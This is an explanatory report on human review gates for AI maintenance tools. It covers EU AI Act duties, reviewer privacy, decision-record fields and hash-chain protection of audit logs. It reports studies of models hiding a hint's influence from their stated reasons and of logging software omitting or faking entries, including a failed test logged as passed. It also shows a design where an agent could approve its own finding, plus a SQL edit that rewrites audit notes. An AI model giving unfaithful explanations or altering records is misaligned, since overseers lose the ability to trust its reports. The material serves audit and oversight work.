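This comparison works only for changes that leave a trace in the software. If a technician opens a panel on engine 2 and enters nothing, the operator depends on someone looking at the engine.

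## What AI law and AI standards add

Maintenance rules mostly cover the work and the people who sign for it, and AI law adds duties concerning the software and the people who oversee it. The most detailed example is the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and sets its heaviest duties for companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems. These duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a tool and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. An airline that buys a maintenance tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

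The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, before its duties for high-risk systems took effect. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text.

### When a maintenance tool is high-risk

A maintenance tool is normally high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Act defines this as a component that has a safety function (its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property) or whose failure endangers people or property. A provider can't avoid the label by advertising the tool as a way to save money. The amended Act excludes tools used solely for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

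The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to maintenance. Detecting that a part needs maintenance can be a safety function if neglecting the part could hurt someone. A false negative, such as a missed fault, can count as a malfunction. A tool can also endanger people by leaving a product in an unsafe state. By that standard, wrongly deferring maintenance is as much a safety matter as making a wrong repair. The guidelines are not final, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

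An operator can work through the classification like this:

1. Is the tool a safety component? If not, a maintenance tool is normally not high-risk.
2. Is it for managing or operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure? If so, it is high-risk under Annex III of the Act, unless an exemption applies.
3. Is it a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on pressure equipment, lifts or machinery? If so, it is high-risk if that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The same applies if the tool is itself such a product.

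The exemptions in Article 6(3) apply only to systems covered by Annex III. A provider can use them if, for example, the tool performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the tool.

These exemptions will rarely help with maintenance recommendations. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that a tool that produces a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role, so its task isn't preparatory. Software that only sorts old work orders by failure code might qualify as a narrow procedural task, but it would lose the exemption if it were part of a larger system whose combined output influenced the decision to repair a pump.

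Adding a human review step doesn't change the classification either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft as making human involvement one of the duties for high-risk systems, with no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

### Three tools under the Act

| Tool | Relevant part of the Act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts failures of a water utility's pumps | Annex III, critical infrastructure | Not high-risk if independent safeguards remain; otherwise possibly high-risk from 2 December 2027 |
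| Recommends inspections of an airliner's engines | Annex I, Section B, aviation | The Act's logging and oversight duties don't apply directly; aviation rules may adopt similar ones |
| Predicts brake wear in a factory press | Annex I, Section B, machinery | Probably high-risk if the tool is part of the press; similar duties due in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

#### The water pump tool

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the draft guidelines' conditions for a tool to be high-risk: it must be a safety component, it must be for one of the listed services, and its operator must be an organisation that its government has designated a "critical entity". The same pump tool could therefore be high-risk at a large city's utility but not at a small town's, if only the city's has been designated.

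Under the draft, "safety component" also has a narrow meaning for infrastructure. The tool must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A tool that detects maintenance needs can meet this condition if neglecting those needs may directly compromise that integrity. But the Commission's examples on the AI Act Service Desk mostly place predictive maintenance outside the high-risk category. These include an infrastructure maintenance tool that is only one precaution among other safeguards, and a gas pipeline tool where existing safety systems continue to work independently. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, by contrast, is high-risk.

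By this reasoning, the pump tool is probably not high-risk if the utility also has pressure alarms, standby pumps and scheduled inspections, but the reasoning doesn't fully account for how a tool can change the behaviour of the people around it. In Harris and Yellen's study, truck technicians made fewer repairs when no alert appeared. If water technicians did the same, a tool that missed a worn bearing could delay its repair even with every other safeguard in place.

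The utility can also change the result by stopping scheduled inspections because it has the tool, since the tool would then no longer be one precaution among several. If the supplier had never intended the tool to replace inspections, the utility might become the provider in law, because the Act transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

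Some of the draft's examples are hard to tell apart. It treats AI that detects anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures. Under the draft, a tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads is not high-risk. A provider whose pump tool falls between such examples would benefit from preparing for the high-risk duties, since many of them make sense for a review gate anyway.

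#### The engine tool

Lawyers differ about how far the Act covers aircraft. Squire Patton Boggs expects many aerospace AI systems to be high-risk because companies use them within aircraft and engines that need type certification. But Annex I's entry for the EU's basic aviation law covers design, production and placing on the market "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and their engines and parts. On a plain reading, that excludes a tool that recommends inspections for an airliner's engine. The tool in the engine example also analyses data for maintenance staff and isn't part of the certified engine.

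The disagreement matters less than it seems because aviation is in Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act. The Act's articles on logs, oversight and deployers don't apply directly to high-risk systems in that section. Instead, the EU has to bring comparable requirements into aviation law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, extends this approach to further parts of the aviation law. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements, which include automatic logs and human oversight but not the deployer's duties. The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some room to adapt the requirements, and nothing changes for an airline until the Commission adopts such rules.

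#### The factory tool

The July regulation moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act applies in full, to Section B. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the substantive requirements will instead come through the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend.

A tool that predicts wear in a press's brake probably has a safety function, because a worn brake may fail to stop the press before it crushes a hand. The tool is high-risk only if the press is on the list of machines subject to stricter assessment. Metal presses that workers load by hand are on that list, but most machines are not. A manufacturer can sometimes assess a listed machine itself by following official standards, but according to the European Commission, this doesn't change the tool's classification.

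The new machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They don't have to reflect Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the rules will require the press's manufacturer to make human oversight possible, but they won't require the factory to assign a competent person to carry it out. Other workplace safety law may fill part of this gap.

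Pressure equipment is still in Section A. The AI Act would apply in full to an AI tool that was a safety component of a new pressure vessel needing third-party assessment. It is less clear how the Act applies when a plant buys a separate tool to analyse the wall thickness of a vessel it has owned for years. The Act covers tools sold independently of the product, but only if they are intended as components of it.

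### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for Annex I. Its stated reasons were delays to the technical standards and national authorities.

Older tools may be exempt for much longer. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk pump tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the new requirements, and its customers can keep using it. The exemption ends when the tool's design changes significantly. Neither the article nor its explanation specifies whether retraining the AI model is such a change, so a supplier that retrains every month should get legal advice before relying on the exemption. Providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may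 affect a city-run water company.

Providers and deployers of AI tools must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who use them, even when the tools aren't high-risk. Since July 2026, the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Useful training for a review gate would cover what the tool can't detect and how often it has been wrong.

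### Logs and human oversight

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 contain the duties most relevant to a review gate. The table applies them to the water pump tool, assuming the tool is high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires | For the pump tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The tool can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | It logs each recommendation and any loss of sensor data |
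| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the tool while it is in use | Reviewers can understand its limits and override it |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | A supplier that runs the tool on its own servers keeps them |
| 26 | Deployer | It assigns competent overseers, monitors the tool and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The utility chooses trained reviewers and gives them enough support |

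#### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires the logs to record events that help to identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor the tool after sale, and monitor its operation. The Act lets the provider decide which events those are. A log that showed a recommendation to replace a pump bearing at 22:00, the model version and the sensor readings might satisfy Article 12 without showing what the reviewer did with the recommendation. The reviewer may have decided in the utility's maintenance management system, which the AI tool doesn't log.

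The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. For maintenance, the appropriate period will often be longer than six months. Suppose a plant used a high-risk tool in January 2028 to decide that a corroded pressure vessel could wait until January 2030. If the plant deleted the logs after six months, it would not have them for the last 18 months of the wait. Sector rules may set longer periods, but they mostly don't cover an AI tool's logs.

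The provider and the deployer each have to keep the logs under their own control, but not the other's. If a supplier's cloud service holds the model's inputs and the utility holds the reviewer's decision, neither has the complete record. The utility's contract should give it access to the supplier's logs, including after the contract ends.

#### What oversight means

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Oversight must suit the risk, the tool's autonomy and the context, so a provider might argue that having someone watch a dashboard with a stop button is enough. When a recommendation could lead to someone being hurt, requiring approval first is the safer way to comply, because the reviewer can catch a mistake before it causes harm.

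The provider must enable overseers, as far as appropriate, to:

- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

The Act mentions over-reliance particularly for tools that recommend decisions to people, as AI maintenance tools do. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings suggest that awareness is a weak remedy, yet a provider could put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and claim to have met this point. Reviewers would benefit more from a screen that shows the original readings and prompts them for a first judgement.

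Pressing the stop button on a tool that only makes recommendations leaves the pump running, perhaps with a fault that nobody is now watching for. The utility should therefore decide in advance which inspections to add whenever the tool is off.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. A planner who can comment on a recommendation but can't reject it lacks that authority. The Act doesn't define support, but an inspector who has to do 60 full reviews in one shift probably doesn't have enough.

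The deployer must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. These include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, so a missed fault could count. After such an accident, the utility would need a record of the decision to work out quickly what it must report.

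Article 13 requires providers to state in the tool's instructions the accuracy they have tested and the known circumstances that can reduce it. Utilities can pass this information on to reviewers. If the tool performs worse on old pumps, for example, the utility can say so in the review packet for each recommendation about an old pump.

#### Who confirmed the result

Two stricter rules in the Act would suit a review gate well. Article 12(3) requires the logs to identify the people who verified a result. Article 14(5) prohibits the deployer from acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

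Both rules apply only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a camera image with a database. They do not cover maintenance tools, even for dangerous equipment. An EU water utility could apparently meet the Act's explicit logging rules without recording which engineer approved postponing a pump repair.

A regulator might argue that monitoring the tool's operation under Article 12(2) requires some record of how often people override it, but this is a stronger reason to count overrides than to name reviewers. Lawmakers explicitly required reviewers' names only for biometric systems, which weakens any claim that the general rule already requires them.

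The operator therefore has to set its own rules for naming reviewers and for second reviews. The wording on biometric systems is a good model for reviewing a recommendation to leave a corroded vessel in service, because "separately verified" rules out a second reviewer who only countersigns the first reviewer's decision.

### EASA's plans for AI

EASA is preparing rules that could bring AI requirements into European aviation maintenance. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general specifications for trustworthy AI. A planned second proposal would apply them to the different fields of aviation. The second proposal matters more to a maintenance organisation, which can't determine from general specifications alone what to add to its procedures or records.

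EASA's concept paper is guidance that feeds into this work. Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, covers more AI techniques than Issue 02, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It also covers Level 3, or "advanced automation", where EASA says the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. A tool that rescheduled engine inspections overnight with nobody watching would presumably be close to this level.

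Until new rules take effect, a European maintenance organisation has to work with the existing ones, but it can use the concept paper when writing its procedures for a gate, since EASA is likely to draw on the paper later.

### Standards for logging and management

The AI Act states duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it meets the requirements that standard covers.

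Two documents cover the subjects of Articles 12 and 14 most closely. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was in draft in 2025, describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in the logs. A planned European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026, the European Union (EU) was still citing the late arrival of standards, so an operator should check which versions are final before writing either document into a contract. The EU has also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product safety laws together.

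ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that adopts it must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Its controls include event logs, at least while a system is in use. An outside body can certify that the company meets the standard. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

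The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and has no official certification. It groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system, document how the oversight works and provide a way to override the system or switch it off. It doesn't specify which fields a log should contain or how long to keep the log.

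Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies what to store about a single decision. An operator could follow both and still be unable to show why a reviewer changed an engine's deadline from hour 12,450 to hour 12,425.

#### The position in the United States

The US has no general federal law with duties like those in Articles 12, 14 and 26. Existing sector rules still apply to maintenance that began with an AI recommendation. Some states have passed AI laws, but these mostly concern either decisions about people, such as hiring, or the developers of the most powerful models. A US company may have to follow the EU Act if it sells a tool in the EU or if people there use the tool's output.

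### The privacy of reviewers

A record with a reviewer's name, decision and reason contains personal data, even though the decision is about an engine. So does a log showing that the reviewer opened the packet at 09:41 and decided at 10:02. Over a year, these records show how fast each reviewer works, how often they disagree with the AI and when they take breaks.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in these records. Among other things, an organisation must collect no more personal data than it needs and must not keep it in a form that identifies people for longer than necessary. But a safety investigator may need to know years later who decided to leave a vessel in service. The AI Act largely leaves this conflict to data protection law. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" the law on personal data,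 provides otherwise.

If a reviewer leaves and asks the operator to delete her name from a release document, the operator has the strongest grounds to refuse when a law requires it to keep the document. It can then refuse for as long as that requirement lasts. The GDPR also allows it to keep data that it needs for legal claims.

Keeping records of rejected recommendations is harder to justify, because most maintenance rules don't require them. The operator would usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which means weighing its reasons for keeping the records against the reviewer's privacy. Preventing accidents is a strong reason, but the reviewer can object, and the operator must then show compelling grounds to continue. The operator should write down its reasons and the retention period before the approval step goes into use, because a policy written after an accident or a complaint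 will look like an excuse.

Much of the conflict disappears if the operator separates the data by purpose. The periods below are suggestions.

| Data | Why the operator needs it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, authority, decision, reason and time | To establish who decided what, and why | As long as the decision record |
| First judgement and the documents opened | To show what the reviewer checked | As long as the decision record |
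| Seconds spent on each screen | To find a badly designed screen or an overloaded shift | Three months, then only totals for the team |
| Each reviewer's error rate | To give feedback and training | One year |

For the longer retention period, the operator should keep the time of the decision and a record of which documents the reviewer opened. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer considered the recommendation carefully or just clicked to approve it. The operator shouldn't collect cursor movements or webcam images at all. For most purposes, it can replace names with codes and store the key separately, so that an analyst can study the decisions without knowing who made them. The coded records are still personal data, because the operator can reverse the code.

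Who can see the records matters as much as how long they are kept. An accident investigator needs the reviewer's name, but a manager who wants to know who grounded the most aircraft last month doesn't. Reviewers who expect managers to use the records against them may write vague explanations, which would make the records less useful for safety.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The AI Act lets countries and collective agreements give workers more protection. In Germany, for instance, a works council generally has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Where the GDPR requires a formal assessment of privacy risks, the deployer must use the information supplied by the AI provider.

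An operator might use a second AI system to score reviewers' reliability or to send difficult cases to those with the best record. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A water utility's software for monitoring reviewers could therefore be high-risk even if the AI tool that recommends pump maintenance is not. The utility can avoid this by having a person check a sample of decisions and by assigning cases according to reviewers' formal authorisations.

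## Writing the decision record and protecting it from alteration

Neither maintenance rules nor AI law specifies in detail what to store about a reviewer's decision, so the operator has to design the record. A decision record is an account of one review: what the AI tool proposed, what the reviewer saw, and who decided what, when and why. It is part of the audit trail, the time-ordered record of every event and change, which an outsider can use to reconstruct what happened. The workflow's saved checkpoints can't serve as an audit trail because programs can edit them.

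### The fields of a decision record

In the last column, "law" means that maintenance rules commonly require a record of the same fact about the work itself, though not about the decision that led to it. The other entries are good practice, although the EU AI Act's logging duties may cover some of them if the tool is high-risk.

| Field | Question it lets an auditor answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
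| Equipment and reading | Which machine was it, and what did the sensor measure? | Law for the equipment, good practice for the reading |
| Model and software versions | Which other recommendations came from the same version? | Good practice |
| Original recommendation | What did the tool propose before anyone changed it? | Good practice |
| Packet as displayed | What could the reviewer see, and what was missing? | Good practice |
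| Reviewer and authorisation | Who decided, and did they have the authority that day? | Law for whoever signs for the work, good practice for the reviewer |
| Decision | What did the reviewer conclude before and after seeing the tool's proposal? | Good practice |
| Edits | What did the reviewer change? | Good practice |
| Reason | Why did the reviewer decide this way? | Good practice |
| Times | Did the reviewer have time to check, and when did the deadline start to run? | Law for the date of the work, good practice for the rest |
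| Work order | Did the job match what the reviewer approved? | Law for a description of the work, good practice for the link |
| Later finding | Was there really a fault? | Law for inspection results, good practice for the link |

If engineers later discover that one version of the model set deadlines too late, they need the version field to find the other engines affected. The field should also cover the sorting rules and automatic checks, since a wrong rule could have sent a dangerous recommendation to a short review. Designers can easily leave this field out, because the versions play no part in the decision.

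In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a similar list for AI agents in general. Each entry includes the automatic checks that ran, their results and the approval prompt the person saw. It also records the action the AI proposed separately from the one the software carried out. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the problems investigators may have to reconstruct. The link to the work order lets them compare the two.

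The work order and the finding don't exist yet when the reviewer decides. The software should add them as later entries that refer to the decision, so that nobody has to reopen the original.

### A complete record and a poor one

A complete record for engine 2 could contain the following entries, with all times in UTC.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment and reading | Engine serial number 41187, in position 2. Oil debris above the alert level at hour 12,400, on 2 March 2026 at 21:55 |
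| Model and software versions | Debris model 3.2, sorting rules 9, review screen 5.1 |
| Original recommendation | ENG2-DEBRIS-12400, version 1: borescope inspection before hour 12,450 (50 flight hours) |
| Packet as displayed | Stored copy and its hash. Contains the debris readings, page 214 of the engine manual (revision 14) and the repair history. Missing: vibration readings from the last two flights |
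| Reviewer and authorisation | Jane Smith, employee 2207, under her own login. Authorised to decide on inspections of this engine type |
| Decision | First judgement at 09:54: borescope inspection before hour 12,425. Final decision, DECISION-88: edit |
| Edits | Deadline changed from 50 to 25 flight hours after the reading, or from hour 12,450 to hour 12,425 |
| Reason | Code: deadline exceeds manual limit. Text: "Page 214 allows 25 flight hours from the reading at this debris level. No vibration data for two flights, so I can't rule out bearing wear." |
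| Times | Request sent on 2 March at 22:00, packet opened on 3 March at 09:41, decision at 10:02 |
| Work order | 7010, issued on 3 March at 10:03: borescope inspection before hour 12,425 |
| Later finding | Inspected on 4 March at 23:10, hour 12,416. Wear on one bearing, engine removed for repair |

A poor record of the same decision might consist of one line: "Engine 2 inspection: approved, J. Smith." From this line, an auditor could no longer establish:

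- which of the two inspectors called J. Smith decided, or whether that person had authority over this engine type
- which engine it was, if the airline has since swapped engines
- whether Smith approved 50 flight hours or 25, and why
- what Smith saw, and whether anyone knew that vibration readings were missing
- whether Smith decided before the inspection or filled in the line afterwards
- whether an AI tool was involved at all

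Suppose the auditor also finds the tool's proposal of hour 12,450 and a work order for hour 12,425. Smith may have caught the mistake. Or Smith may have approved 50 hours without opening the manual, and a planner may have picked an earlier date because the hangar was free. The engine was safe in both cases, but in the second case the review failed and the operator has no way of finding out.

### Storing the packet or a reference to it

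A reference takes up less space than a copy, but it may not lead to the same evidence later. A link to page 214 of the manual could open a newer revision, and a sensor database might replace old readings with daily averages.

For a full review, the software should store the packet as the reviewer saw it, including the data, so that an engineer can recalculate the debris trend, and an image of the screen, which would show if a graph had failed to load. If each packet takes up 5 megabytes, 150 reviews a month need 9 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. Large files such as borescope videos can stay where they are, provided the record contains their hashes and nobody deletes the files before the record expires.

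Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content, store it separately, and put only its hash in the record. The operator can then give an auditor the content of some reviews without revealing the others. But if the operator loses the content, the hash proves only that some content existed.

Separate storage also makes it easier to delete personal data on time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an access-control system for AI agents that erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries themselves and logs the erasure. An operator could do the same with data such as the seconds a reviewer spent on each screen. A hash alone doesn't hide a name, because someone could hash every employee's name and compare the results. The software should combine the name with a random value before hashing it, and later delete that value too.

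### Coded reasons or free text

A record needs both codes, which are easy to count, and free text, which can contain the fact that decided the case. The text can be short if it names something another person can check, such as a manual page or a missing reading, but "Reviewed and found acceptable" names nothing they can check.

Some evidence suggests that structured fields make records easier to search. In a simulated investigation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of an ordinary log for the automatic checks on an action returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of structured fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers designed both the incident and the questions, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations. Adding structure years later also takes work, as it did for the chiller operator whose old work orders needed 137 new codes.

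The list of codes should be short enough to read each time, with entries such as "deadline exceeds manual limit", "evidence missing", "already repaired", "wrong equipment" and "other". If reviewers often choose "other", the list needs a new code. The software shouldn't draft the reviewer's explanation. A reviewer in a hurry would accept a well-written draft, and the record would then contain the AI's reasoning under the reviewer's name.

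### Rejected and expired recommendations

The operator should record rejected recommendations in as much detail as approved ones and link them to what happened next. If a scheduled inspection finds a worn bearing four months after a reviewer rejected a warning about it, the software should attach the finding to the rejection. Otherwise, neither the reviewer nor the operator will learn that the warning was right.

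A recommendation that expired without an answer needs a record too. The record should show whom the software alerted, when, and what happened to the equipment in the meantime, even though there is no decision or reason to include. The same applies to recommendations that the automatic checks stopped before a reviewer saw them, and to requests that engineers cancelled during an upgrade. Without these records, an auditor can't tell an expired request from a deleted one.

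### Why a model's explanation is not proof

When a language model explains a recommendation, it generates more text, and even a fluent explanation may leave out what actually influenced the recommendation. A record that stores the explanation as the reason for the output may therefore be incomplete.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the model's "thinking" text (the working it generates before answering) mentioned the hint but its answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A person who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases. Young identified mentions by keyword search, which can miss paraphrases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

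The thinking text isn't a full account either. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study, used AI judges as well as text patterns and found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

In the engine example, the tool might propose 50 hours because an old work order for a different engine contained that number, and then write a sensible paragraph about the debris trend. An engineer could test this by removing the old work order from the input and rerunning the tool. The test requires the exact input and model version. It also takes several runs, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations, and even removing a comma can change the result.

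Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that suppliers may prohibit storing it. At a review gate, the operator should still keep any explanation that the reviewer saw, because it may have influenced the decision. The record should label the explanation as AI output and keep it separate from the reviewer's reason.

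### Protecting the records step by step

People often miss alterations when they read a record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to each of 115 records of AI agents' programming work. Three people read each copy, and by majority vote they identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The operator therefore has to protect the records through how it stores them.

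1. **Append-only storage.** The review service's database account can add and read entries but can't change or delete them. Some storage services go further and refuse all deletions until a date that the operator has set.
2. **Separate administrators.** The people who run the maintenance management system have no administrator rights over the records, and the people who run the record store can't change work orders. Someone who wanted to hide a late inspection would then need help from the other team.
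3. **Trusted time.** The server sets the time of each entry, because reviewers can change the clocks on their laptops. An administrator can also change the server's clock, so the operator should regularly send a hash to an outside timestamp service, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time.
4. **A hash chain.** Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a change to an old entry no longer fits the entries after it.
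5. **An outside copy.** The software regularly sends the latest hash to someone who can't change the records, such as an external auditor.

An outside timestamp prevents backdating, but it doesn't establish when the reviewer made the decision. If the reviewer decides on Tuesday and the software stores the decision on Friday, the timestamp will be from Friday.

#### A chain of three records

Suppose engine 2 was inspected at hour 12,431, six hours late. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simplified version that multiplies the previous record's hash by 3, adds the hour in the new record and keeps the last three digits.

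| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool proposes hour 12,450 | 0 | 450 |
| 2 | The reviewer sets hour 12,425 | 450 | 775 |
| 3 | The technician inspects at hour 12,431 | 775 | 756 |

For record 2, the calculation is 3 × 450 + 12,425 = 13,775, which gives 775.

Someone now changes the deadline in record 2 to hour 12,450 to make the inspection look on time. The correct hash for the altered record is 800.

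| What the person changes | Where checking fails |
|---|---|
| Only the deadline in record 2 | At record 2, because the content gives 800 and the stored hash is 775 |
| Also record 2's own hash, to 800 | At record 3, which still contains 775 as the previous hash |
| Also the previous hash in record 3, to 800 | At record 3, because the content now gives 831 and the stored hash is 756 |
| Also record 3's own hash, to 831 | Nowhere in the chain, but an outside copy of 756 exposes the change |

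With the toy hash, a forger could add 1,000 hours to a deadline and get the same three digits. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same result.

The checking program is short. Like the one in *aiAuthZ*, this version starts at the first entry and reports where the chain breaks and how:

```python
def entry_hash(previous, number, record):
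    text = json.dumps([previous, number, record], sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def first_break(entries, outside):         # outside: a number and hash kept elsewhere
    previous = "0" * 64                    # the agreed starting value
    for n, e in enumerate(entries, start=1):
        if e["number"] != n:
            return n, "entry missing or out of order"
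        if e["previous_hash"] != previous:
            return n, "does not follow the entry before"
        if e["hash"] != entry_hash(previous, n, e["record"]):
            return n, "content changed"
        if n == outside["number"] and e["hash"] != outside["hash"]:
            return n, "differs from the outside copy"
        previous = e["hash"]
    if len(entries) < outside["number"]:
        return len(entries) + 1, "log cut short"
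    return None
```

#### Why the outside copy matters

Without an outside copy, a hash chain is weakest at its end. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and checking the chain alone revealed nine of the edits. The edit to the last event went undetected because no later event contained that event's hash. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its chain check accepts a truncated or even empty log.

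Someone who controls the whole store can also keep two versions of the log, both with valid chains, and show them to different auditors. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, checking the chain alone never detected this, but comparing the log with an outside copy always did.

Any record added after the latest hash was copied outside the system can still be rewritten. If the software sends the hash once a day, someone could alter the decisions made in the hours before an accident, which an investigator needs most. The software should therefore send the hash after every full review. With 150 safety-relevant reviews a month, this adds very little load.

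Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, for an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party in advance. An airline and its maintenance contractor can instead name a timestamp service in their contract. *Mandato* (2026) uses such a service to put standard timestamps on regular summaries of its log.

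### What a chain cannot prove

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the entries are true. If a reviewer writes that she checked page 214 when she never opened it, the chain will preserve the false statement.

A hash chain also can't show that the software recorded everything. Dai and colleagues demonstrated both problems with a programming agent. They made the software around the model omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs. The researchers had kept a separate log of the traffic between the software and the model, and comparing the two logs revealed every omission and addition.

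Omissions also happen by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified, widely used programming agent omitted some of the model's tool requests from its logs, and nothing in those logs indicated a gap. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent-building frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

At least two independent systems should therefore record the important events at a review gate. The aircraft's data system can record alerts, the review service can record decisions, and the maintenance management system can record work orders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends naming, before an audit begins, who writes each record. Suppose an operator claims that an authorised reviewer approved every deferral in March. If the decision log is complete, one deferral without a recorded approval would disprove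 this. To support the claim, the auditor needs a list of all the deferrals from a system that the gate's operators don't control.

Two logs can agree and both be wrong if they depend on the same source. In another experiment by Dai and colleagues, the software reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own log, so the log of the model's traffic also showed a pass. Only a log of the test program showed the failure. Similarly, if a faulty data link sends the wrong debris level to both the AI tool and the review service, their records will contain the same wrong value.

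### Testing a published design

Chethan (2026), in *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads*, describes software that combines data from 11 simulated factory systems and looks for problems, such as sensors without alarms. It saves each AI finding as a "card" in a database table, and a person approves, rejects or defers it.

The design has several good features. Each card contains the complete finding, with its statistics and the source of each piece of evidence. The software requires written notes for every rejection, partly to discourage people from dismissing inconvenient findings. For each status change, it adds the time, the action, the reviewer's identity and any notes to a history field.

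Chethan calls this history "a tamper-evident log for regulatory compliance", meaning that any alteration would leave a detectable sign. But the history is in an ordinary field of a PostgreSQL database, in a format called JSONB that users can edit. If the field's name is `audit_trail`, anyone with permission to update the table can replace the first note with one command:

```sql
UPDATE insight_card
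SET audit_trail = jsonb_set(audit_trail, '{0,notes}', '"Checked against the manual"')
WHERE id = 'the card to alter';
```

The original note disappears from the table, and nothing in the field shows that it existed. The rule about notes doesn't prevent this, because the software enforces it in its programming interface, which this command bypasses.

Chethan acknowledges that the system has no electronic signatures and doesn't meet established standards for audit trail integrity. By his account, the AI's tools also run without any check on who is calling them, so an AI agent could apparently approve its own finding. He says a production version would need access controls on tools that change a review's status.

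| In the published design | What an operator would have to add |
|---|---|
| History in an editable field | A separate append-only table with a hash chain and an outside copy of the latest hash |
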